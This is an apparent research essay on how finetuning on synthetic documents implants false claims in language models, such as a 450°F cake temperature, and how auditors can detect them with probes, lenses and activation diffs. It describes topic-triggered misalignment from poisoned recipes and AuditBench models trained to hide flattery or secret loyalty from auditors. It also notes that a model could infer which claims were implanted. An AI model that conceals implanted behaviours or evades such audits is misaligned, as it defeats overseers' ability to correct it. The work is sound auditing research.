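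A model may be able to tie what it learns to a topic rather than a fixed string, which is roughly what it would need to do with the events of a novel. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip.

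For a false claim, the remedy remains a prediction. Contrasting articles that give 350°F also teach the right temperature directly, so weaker belief in 450°F wouldn't prove that the disclaimer mattered. A test would therefore also need a control model trained on the same mix with every disclaimer removed. It is also unclear whether contrasting documents for some claims would keep the model from believing other claims that carry the same disclaimer.

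Adding contrasting examples to the training data can strengthen what the model does when the trigger is present. Clarke and colleagues finetuned a model on examples of cheating with an inoculation prompt, then tested it for wider misalignment under that prompt. The misalignment rate was 6.7%, slightly above the original model's 4.3%. Adding ordinary answers with an ordinary assistant prompt to the training data raised it to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at about 4.5%.

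*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that giving a small set of clean examples an ordinary prompt instead of the inoculation prompt reduced average leakage of the unwanted trait across six experiments, and that using varied prompts reduced it further. In one of the six, on poetic style, a single ordinary prompt increased leakage. The contrast between prompts seems to help the model distinguish the context more sharply, which helps with fiction but may allow a denied claim to return.

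### Training on answers written with the document in view

Another approach uses the model's ability to read a disclaimer in its prompt. Park and colleagues applied it to their news items with a method called Self-QA, in which models write questions and answers with the news in their prompt and are then trained on them. Larger models trained this way were nearly as accurate in mathematics and coding as they were with the news in context. Training on paraphrases helped much less.

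Self-QA is a simple form of context distillation, which transfers what a model does with a text in its prompt into its weights. Other forms compare probabilities for every possible next token. With d as the document, x as a question and y as an answer, a typical objective is to minimise

Σ_t D_KL( P₀(· | d, x, y_<t) ‖ P(· | x, y_<t) )

where P₀ is the original model, P is the model in training and y_<t is the answer so far. Only the original model sees the document.

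To preserve the framing of the cake article, a developer would put the article and its disclaimer in the original model's prompt and ask how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake. If the model took the warning into account, it would answer 350°F, perhaps adding that some texts give a false figure. The developer would then train on that question and answer without the article. This adds a training example in which the model answers a plain question correctly, which ordinary finetuning on the article lacks. It also ties the right answer to the subject alone, so both the loss account and the storage account predict that the method should work.

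Park and colleagues' news items carried no disclaimers, so this use of the method is untested. It would also pass on any mistakes the original model made while reading. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's tests, the original Qwen3-8B acted on a false fact in its prompt in 30% of responses, usually citing the prompt as its source. Their prompts contained no warning, and adding one should lower that rate, but a developer would still need to check the answers before training on them.

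The questions have to cover everything the model should learn from the document, and the quality of the writer matters. When Park and colleagues trained models of different sizes on one another's questions and answers, the training worked only when the model was capable and the data was good. Adding the original conversation about the news back into the training examples would cause contextual shadowing, and training on the disclaimed articles separately would again risk implanting the claim.

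### Filtering the claim out

A developer can also remove the claim before training. All three accounts predict that this should work, because the model never has to produce "450" after "cakes are baked at". The closest test is the bushfire experiment, in which a model trained on neutral text rarely asserted arson arrests.

Filtering out a claim also removes its framing. A model that has never seen a rumour can't learn from a fact-check that the rumour is false, and a model trained on a novel without its events can't discuss the plot. Rewriting the text may preserve more than filtering does. A fact-check could state that cakes bake at 350°F without repeating the false figure, though the model still wouldn't learn that the false figure is circulating.

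It is also difficult to find every instance of a claim. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately wrote some documents that only assumed the false fact as background or mentioned it in passing. A filter that looked for explicit statements of the claim could miss these documents, and a stricter filter would remove more of the surrounding true material.

Examining documents one at a time can also miss effects that depend on the rest of the data. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, a filter allowed only lists of whole numbers into the data, yet the model learned to answer in German. This transfer requires the model that writes the data and the model that learns from them to start from the same weights, so it is a greater concern for synthetic documents than for ordinary web text. But the researchers found a similar effect without a shared model, using obsolete bird names from a book published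 in 1838. A model finetuned on 600 of these examples, all addressed to Michael, rarely wrote as if it were living in the nineteenth century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with current bird names, addressed to other people, it did so in about 72% of its responses to Michael.

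## Auditing a finetuned model for implanted claims

Inspecting documents one at a time can miss what a model learns from the whole dataset, so a developer may also need to examine the finetuned model. An auditor may want to know the topic of the finetuning, which false claim the model now accepts, and whether the training text presented that claim as false or fictional. The remedy depends on how the text presented the claim. If the documents asserted it, the developer should look for bad sources, but if they denied it, the sources may be sound fact-checks and the fault lies in how the developer trained on them.

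How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the model. Anyone with a chat window can question it, but reading its activations usually requires the weights, and some comparisons also require the weights from before finetuning.

### Questions about a suspected claim

An auditor who suspects that a particular claim was implanted can ask about it directly. A false answer shows that the model asserts the claim, but it may come from an association with little influence on the model's other outputs, as in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals. Indirect prompts, such as a request for smart-oven code, help show whether the model also uses the claim. Adversarial questions test how firmly the model maintains the claim when challenged.

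In one adversarial test, Slocum and colleagues showed a model its own answer, said it came from a different model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. Finetuned models usually missed the falsehood unless the claim was among the least plausible. For example, one model was finetuned to believe that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment on abortion, which they in fact rejected. It raised minor objections about the resulting abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. A model that had only been prompted to believe the claim identified the error and gave the real result. In another test, surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses did not weaken the finetuned models' belief.

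Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was. Its belief in the claims hardly changed with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. One reasoning trace included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. The model switched between the false claim and the true one while reasoning at most about 10% of the time, usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. A reasoning trace can therefore show that the model still has the competing fact, even when its final answer is wrong.

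None of the documents in these tests carried a warning. When the training documents disclaim a claim, a hostile question might make the model more likely to assert it. Slocum and colleagues' prompt, which says that the model has just been finetuned on something false, resembles the warning in the cake documents, so it could bring the claim back the way inoculation prompts can bring back a trait. An auditor should compare answers with and without such a prompt. If the false answer is more common with the prompt, the claim may depend on a context that resembles the warning.

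### Searching for an unknown claim

Auditors often don't know what to ask about, but they can ask about many subjects and look for a topic that keeps coming up. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done well in trials and won unanimous support from an advisory committee. When they asked how American regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model offered Relyvrio as an example and cited the false trial result. It also mentioned the drug in advice on choosing a career in health policy. The researchers counted every mention of the drug, accurate or not, so an auditor who found the topic this way would still have to identify the implanted claim.

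Slocum and colleagues also told models that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked them to identify it. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes named the implanted claim, but they did so about as often when told the information was true. The researchers conclude that these answers reflect how prominent the topic has become in the model, regardless of whether the model treats the claim as true. So if a model names cake temperatures when asked about false training data, this doesn't show that it remembers a disclaimer.

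Mixing in web text made such answers less common, and adding the masked tag almost eliminated them. A conversation worked better than a single question. When a second model that did not know the topic spent four turns helping the finetuned model work out what it had learned, the finetuned model could often identify the claim accurately.

Slocum and colleagues also asked models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, and many responded with the implanted claim. This is probably because the finetuning documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. The researchers advise anyone who builds test models for auditors to remove this clue, because it makes the audit artificially easy.

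The quirk is also relevant to the loss of framing, because it shows that finetuning can evidently connect a claim with a description of it. The documents described their claims as unexpected, and the models could later produce those claims when asked for something unexpected. Unlike a fixed disclaimer, these descriptions varied in wording and probably often appeared close to the claim. The question also went from the description to the claim, a direction that training could reward. An auditor could test for a disclaimer in the same way, by asking the model for false statements about baking.

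Automated auditors can run such searches on a larger scale. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. They then gave a language model agent different sets of tools for auditing these models. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under audit. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. The benchmark covers 14 behaviours but no factual claims, so it doesn't measure how well an auditor would find a false oven temperature. But its results suggest that an auditor's success on SDF models may overstate how well it would do on models trained in other ways.

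### A proposed paired test

Asking a model about a claim does not show what it learned about the claim's source. An auditor could use a paired test, with separate questions about the claim and its source. None of the experiments described here used this proposed test.

The auditor would ask the model in one chat how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake. The auditor would then start a fresh chat, so that neither question affects the other, say that some texts give 450°F, and ask whether those texts carried a warning that they were false. The table shows how to interpret the answers.

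| Oven temperature | Status of the texts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 450°F | They carried a warning | The model linked the warning to the claim but doesn't use it |
| 450°F | They carried no warning | The model never learned the warning, or learned it without linking it to the claim |
| 350°F | They carried a warning | The framing took hold, or the model inferred a warning from what it knows about baking |
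| 350°F | They carried no warning | The model did not adopt the claim |

The question about the texts is the weaker half of the test because a model may answer as if the question's premise were true, much as models named the same topic whether Slocum and colleagues called it true or false. A researcher should therefore first try the test on a model with a known training history, such as one from the experiment proposed earlier, in which half of the new claims have a disclaimer. With 40 invented claims, a model that guessed whether each one had a disclaimer would have less than a 1% chance of getting 28 or more right.

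The disclaimer comes before the claim in the documents, so the researcher should also ask in that order, by having the model list claims that came with a warning. If the model can list these claims but can't give the status of a named one, it has learned the link only from disclaimer to claim. Jang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar formats suggest that both questions need several wordings.

For fiction, Sutradhar and Roger used a measure that could serve as the second half of the test. They asked whether an entity e was real or fictional, began the model's answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

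p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

After finetuning on a novel, an auditor could calculate p(e) for the novel's characters and towns, but a high value might not be specific to the novel. Sutradhar and Roger measured p(e) for 24 invented names, such as the Ondari River, that had nothing to do with the finetuning. The average was 0.008 in the original Qwen3-8B and 0.343 across 25 models, each finetuned on documents asserting one false fact. For famous fictional entities such as Hogwarts, p(e) rose only from 0.002 to 0.063. Finetuning on confident falsehoods apparently makes a model more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real. The auditor would therefore need to compare p(e) for the novel's names with p(e) for invented names that the model has never seen.

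### What truth probes detect

With access to activations, an auditor can test a claim without relying on the model's answer. A truth probe takes the vector h from one layer and calculates

P(true) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training on statements of known truth sets the vector w and the number b.

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probes on vectors from layer 35 of the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The 200 training statements assigned entities to categories, for example by calling an airline a company (true) or an artist (false). The researchers converted multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim into pairs of statements, one true and one false. They counted the claim as implanted only when the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

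The probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, except the most egregious. They did the same when the researchers put the claim in the model's prompt without any finetuning, even though prompted models often abandoned such claims in debate. A result of "true" may therefore show only that the model is going along with the text in its context. When the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probes' scores for the false claims dropped more in prompted models than in finetuned ones.

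The format of the statements also matters. When the researchers wrote them as chat exchanges, the probe scored the false claims high even in the original model, which had never trained on them. The probe therefore probably worked less well in this format. An auditor should also run the probe on the original model, or on other statements in the same format whose truth value is known.

If a claim came with a warning in training, a result of "true" would suggest that the warning had not made the model represent the claim as false. A result of "false" could come from pretraining alone, so the auditor would again need a control model trained without the warning.

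Slocum and colleagues then used a more demanding method, adversarial probing, to test whether any single direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They finetuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true claims, and added 20 topics that were not in the finetuning data. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on layer 15 vectors from the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. Unlike the standard probe, which was trained only on general knowledge, this one could learn from other implanted falsehoods in the same model. Because some of the implanted claims were true, it could not rely only on signs that a claim came from synthetic documents.

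This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the false claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers removed the true implanted claims from its training data, it still missed the post-cutoff claims but caught more of the pre-cutoff ones, probably because it could now use traces of synthetic training as well as signs of falsehood.

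The method is impractical for most audits because it needs dozens of labelled claims implanted in the same model. Even with those labels, the probe could not distinguish the most plausible implanted claims from real knowledge, which gives an idea of how hard the problem is.

### Why separability does not prove disbelief

When the adversarial probe identifies a falsehood, the model may seem to represent the claim as false. To find out what the probe was using, Slocum and colleagues analysed a similar probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the probe's direction with each feature's direction and examined the 20 features with the strongest alignment, positive or negative. A positive score associates a feature with truth, and a negative score with implanted falsehood.

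| Type of text that activates the feature | Alignment with "true" |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical scenarios, such as lifting an elephant with a helium balloon | −0.26 |
| Traditional or cautious choices | +0.31 |
| Classification labels such as "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Things described as normal or typical | +0.34 |

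The false-statement features are to be expected in a truth probe. The features for normal and traditional things probably reflect the documents' style. If the documents kept describing their claims as surprising, a probe could detect an implanted claim by its lack of normality, even in a model that fully accepts the claim. Slocum and colleagues warn that other accidental features of training could separate implanted claims from others in the same way. These traces are not necessarily harmless, because a model that knew about SDF might use them to infer that a claim was suspect.

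The hypothetical feature is the most interesting for framing because it suggests that the model may represent implanted claims somewhat like imagined situations. But the documents presented their claims as fact, so the model can't have learned this from a fiction label. Claims such as gravity following an inverse cube law may resemble thought experiments. A researcher could test whether a label contributes by training two models on the same claims, one with fiction labels and one without, and comparing how strongly the feature activates.

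### Reading words of doubt in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger's Jacobian lens looks for something more specific than a direction that separates two groups of statements, namely words such as "false" among those that a middle-layer vector points towards. For a residual stream vector h at layer l, the lens calculates a score for every token as

scores = U · norm(J_l h)

where J_l is a matrix that converts the vector into the form used by the final layer, norm is the model's last rescaling step, and U is its final matrix. Applying U to a middle-layer vector without the conversion gives a cruder result. The researchers fitted the matrices on 24 general texts using the original Qwen3-8B.

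They then took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted how many were on a list of English and Chinese words for falsehood, error and confusion. The table gives the average count for layers 16 to 28 just after the model read a fact enclosed in a tag in its prompt.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average count of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
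| Finetuned on one false fact | The fact it had trained on | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | A false fact used to train another model | 0.324 |

Refitting the lens on each finetuned model did not change the main results, so poor lens fit probably doesn't explain the low count for a model's own false fact.

Some training can suppress these words more broadly. Sutradhar and Roger took their models trained to accept any fact in the tag and tested them on simple false statements from another dataset. When the statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, the average count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, it dropped from 1.46 to nearly zero. An auditor should include some unrelated falsehoods as controls. If the count is low for those too, the auditor can infer little from a low count for the suspected claim.

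The lens results also only partly match the models' behaviour. The lens found the most signs of doubt in the original model, which kept asserting a false fact after two rebuttals in only 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model trained to accept tagged facts. Within that trained model, the number of signs of doubt about a fact did not predict how firmly the model held to it (a correlation of 0.03). After further training that rewarded the model for using the facts without mentioning the tag, the correlation was −0.37, meaning that after the rebuttals the model was less likely to keep asserting facts with more signs of doubt.

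These results may not conflict with those from the standard truth probes, which classified false claims in a prompt as true, because the tests differed in several ways. Slocum and colleagues used a larger model and the most persuasive of 20 prompts, and read the activations at the end of an answer. Sutradhar and Roger stated the claim in one sentence and read the activations before the model answered. A model could represent a claim as false on reading it and then as true while answering as if it were true. An auditor who reads the activations at only one of these points could miss the change.

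The lens is one of the more promising ways to look for a framing that the model has linked to a claim but doesn't use. The auditor would state the claim in the prompt and compare the counts in two models, one finetuned with the disclaimer and one without. A higher count with the disclaimer would suggest that training had stored some doubt about the claim. For fiction, the word list would also need terms such as "imaginary" and "novel". The auditor has to know or guess the claim before using the lens, so they would have to search for the topic first.

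### Comparing the model before and after finetuning

An auditor who has a model from before and after finetuning can ask both versions the same questions and look for answers that changed. Comparing their activations may reveal the topic of the finetuning texts even if none of the questions are about it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes readable traces of this kind in models finetuned on a narrow set of texts.

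Slocum and colleagues tested the method on six implanted claims. They ran the original and finetuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the vectors at layer 15. They then calculated the average difference:

d = mean(h_finetuned) − mean(h_original)

To interpret d, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name the word a vector represents. They took the 20 most likely tokens, and another model judged how many related to the implanted claim. They also added more of d to the finetuned model's activations while it wrote (steering), which pushed the model further in the direction finetuning had moved it.

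Both methods revealed a lot about the implanted information, although the web text was unrelated to it. The words from the first method mainly identify a topic. For the cake documents, a list containing "oven" and "baking" would show an auditor where to look, but not whether the model had learned a right or wrong temperature. Steering reveals more, because the steered model wrote text that resembled its training documents in style and content.

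These traces faded when the researchers mixed in ordinary web text. Using fewer synthetic documents also weakened the traces, but it weakened the belief too. With 8,000 synthetic documents, adding web text reduced the traces and preserved the belief, but required much more computing. The method is therefore best suited to narrow finetuning. If a large, varied dataset included a few fact-checks on baking, the average difference would probably reveal little about cakes.

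An auditor can also examine the weight changes. This should be easiest with a rank-1 adapter, which has only one input direction and one output direction in each matrix. Slocum and colleagues suggest that their rank-1 results could help such research, but they did not try to read a claim from an adapter. Most developers also have no reason to train a rank-1 adapter that takes ten passes to work well.

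### Detecting and reversing an edit

Researchers have built detectors for facts changed by knowledge editing, which could help an auditor who has no copy of the original model. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested four editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They attempted 1,000 edits in each setting and kept those that worked on a reworded prompt. They then tested whether a classifier could separate edited facts from unedited ones using the vector at the prompt's last token, the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens, or both.

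Simple classifiers worked well with little training data, and also worked when the training and test examples came from different models with the same ancestor. An auditor could therefore train a detector on edits to one version of a public model, then use the detector on a suspicious version. Some editing methods leave clearer traces than others. ROME, and to a lesser extent MEMIT, sharply raised the probability of the new answer and made edited facts linearly separable from unedited ones in the final layer. The other two methods, which use a second network to calculate the weight changes, left the two linearly inseparable in the researchers' analysis.

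High confidence alone is a poor sign of an edit, because the probability a model gives to an edited fact varies greatly between models. Holmov and colleagues measured the average probability of original facts before a ROME edit and of new facts after it. The averages were 0.045 and 0.866 in GPT-2 XL, but only about 0.00002 and 0.0002 in the Llama model.

Youssef and colleagues left finetuning for future research. Results from the adversarial probes, which also classify claims from internal vectors, suggest that a detector could catch many implausible finetuned claims but would miss plausible ones. Even a working detector would show only that a claim came from later training, not whether it was a false claim, a correct update or a disclaimed rumour.

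A shared mask reverses ROME and MEMIT edits. If finetuned claims also depended on a common set of weights, an auditor could remove those weights and see which answers changed, though Holmov and colleagues did not test this. One obstacle is that ROME always writes to the same layer using the same procedure, whereas finetuning can spread a claim over many layers and store part of it for retrieval at the last token. The narrow bias on unrelated text might be common to finetuned models, but removing it might make a model mention the topic less without changing its belief.

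Cost is another obstacle, since replacing the 3,000 ROME edits used for the mask with finetuning runs would require about $240,000 of synthetic documents, at $80 per claim. For MEMIT, Holmov and colleagues trained the mask on one batch of 1,000 edits and tested it on a different batch. A researcher might reduce this cost with a similar design, by implanting many claims in each of two finetuned models, then training a mask on one model and testing it on the other.

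Even a successful mask would not show how the documents framed the claim, because it would restore the answer of 350°F whether they had asserted the false temperature or denied it. An auditor who has the original weights can get the same answer by prompting the original model.

### Looking for the framing itself

None of these experiments audited a model trained on documents with disclaimers, so we can only infer how well the methods would detect lost framing. Two further tests could check for the disclaimer directly.

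One test would try to recover the training text. If every cake document began with the same warning, the finetuned model probably learned to produce it. An auditor who knows the topic could give the original and finetuned models a typical document opening and compare the probabilities they assign to words such as "false" and "synthetic". Without knowing the topic, the auditor could steer the finetuned model to write in the style of its training documents, then check whether warnings appear. Either method could reveal that the data called the claim false, even if the model always answers 450°F, but neither would show that the model had connected the warning to the claim. The test would also miss a disclaimer that the developer had excluded from the loss, because the model would not have been trained to predict it.

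The other test would adapt adversarial probing to look for that connection. A researcher would finetune one model on 40 false claims of similar plausibility, half with a disclaimer and half with a neutral notice of the same length. They would then train a probe on 39 claims to separate the two groups, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each claim. The prompts would contain only the claims. If the probe worked on the held-out claims, the weights would contain some trace of which claims had come with a disclaimer.

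That trace might still not represent falsehood. A disclaimer could, for example, make the model learn a claim slightly less well, and the probe could be detecting that difference. To check, the researcher could compare only claims that the model outputs with similar confidence, then use the Jacobian lens to see whether the disclaimed ones produce more words for falsehood.
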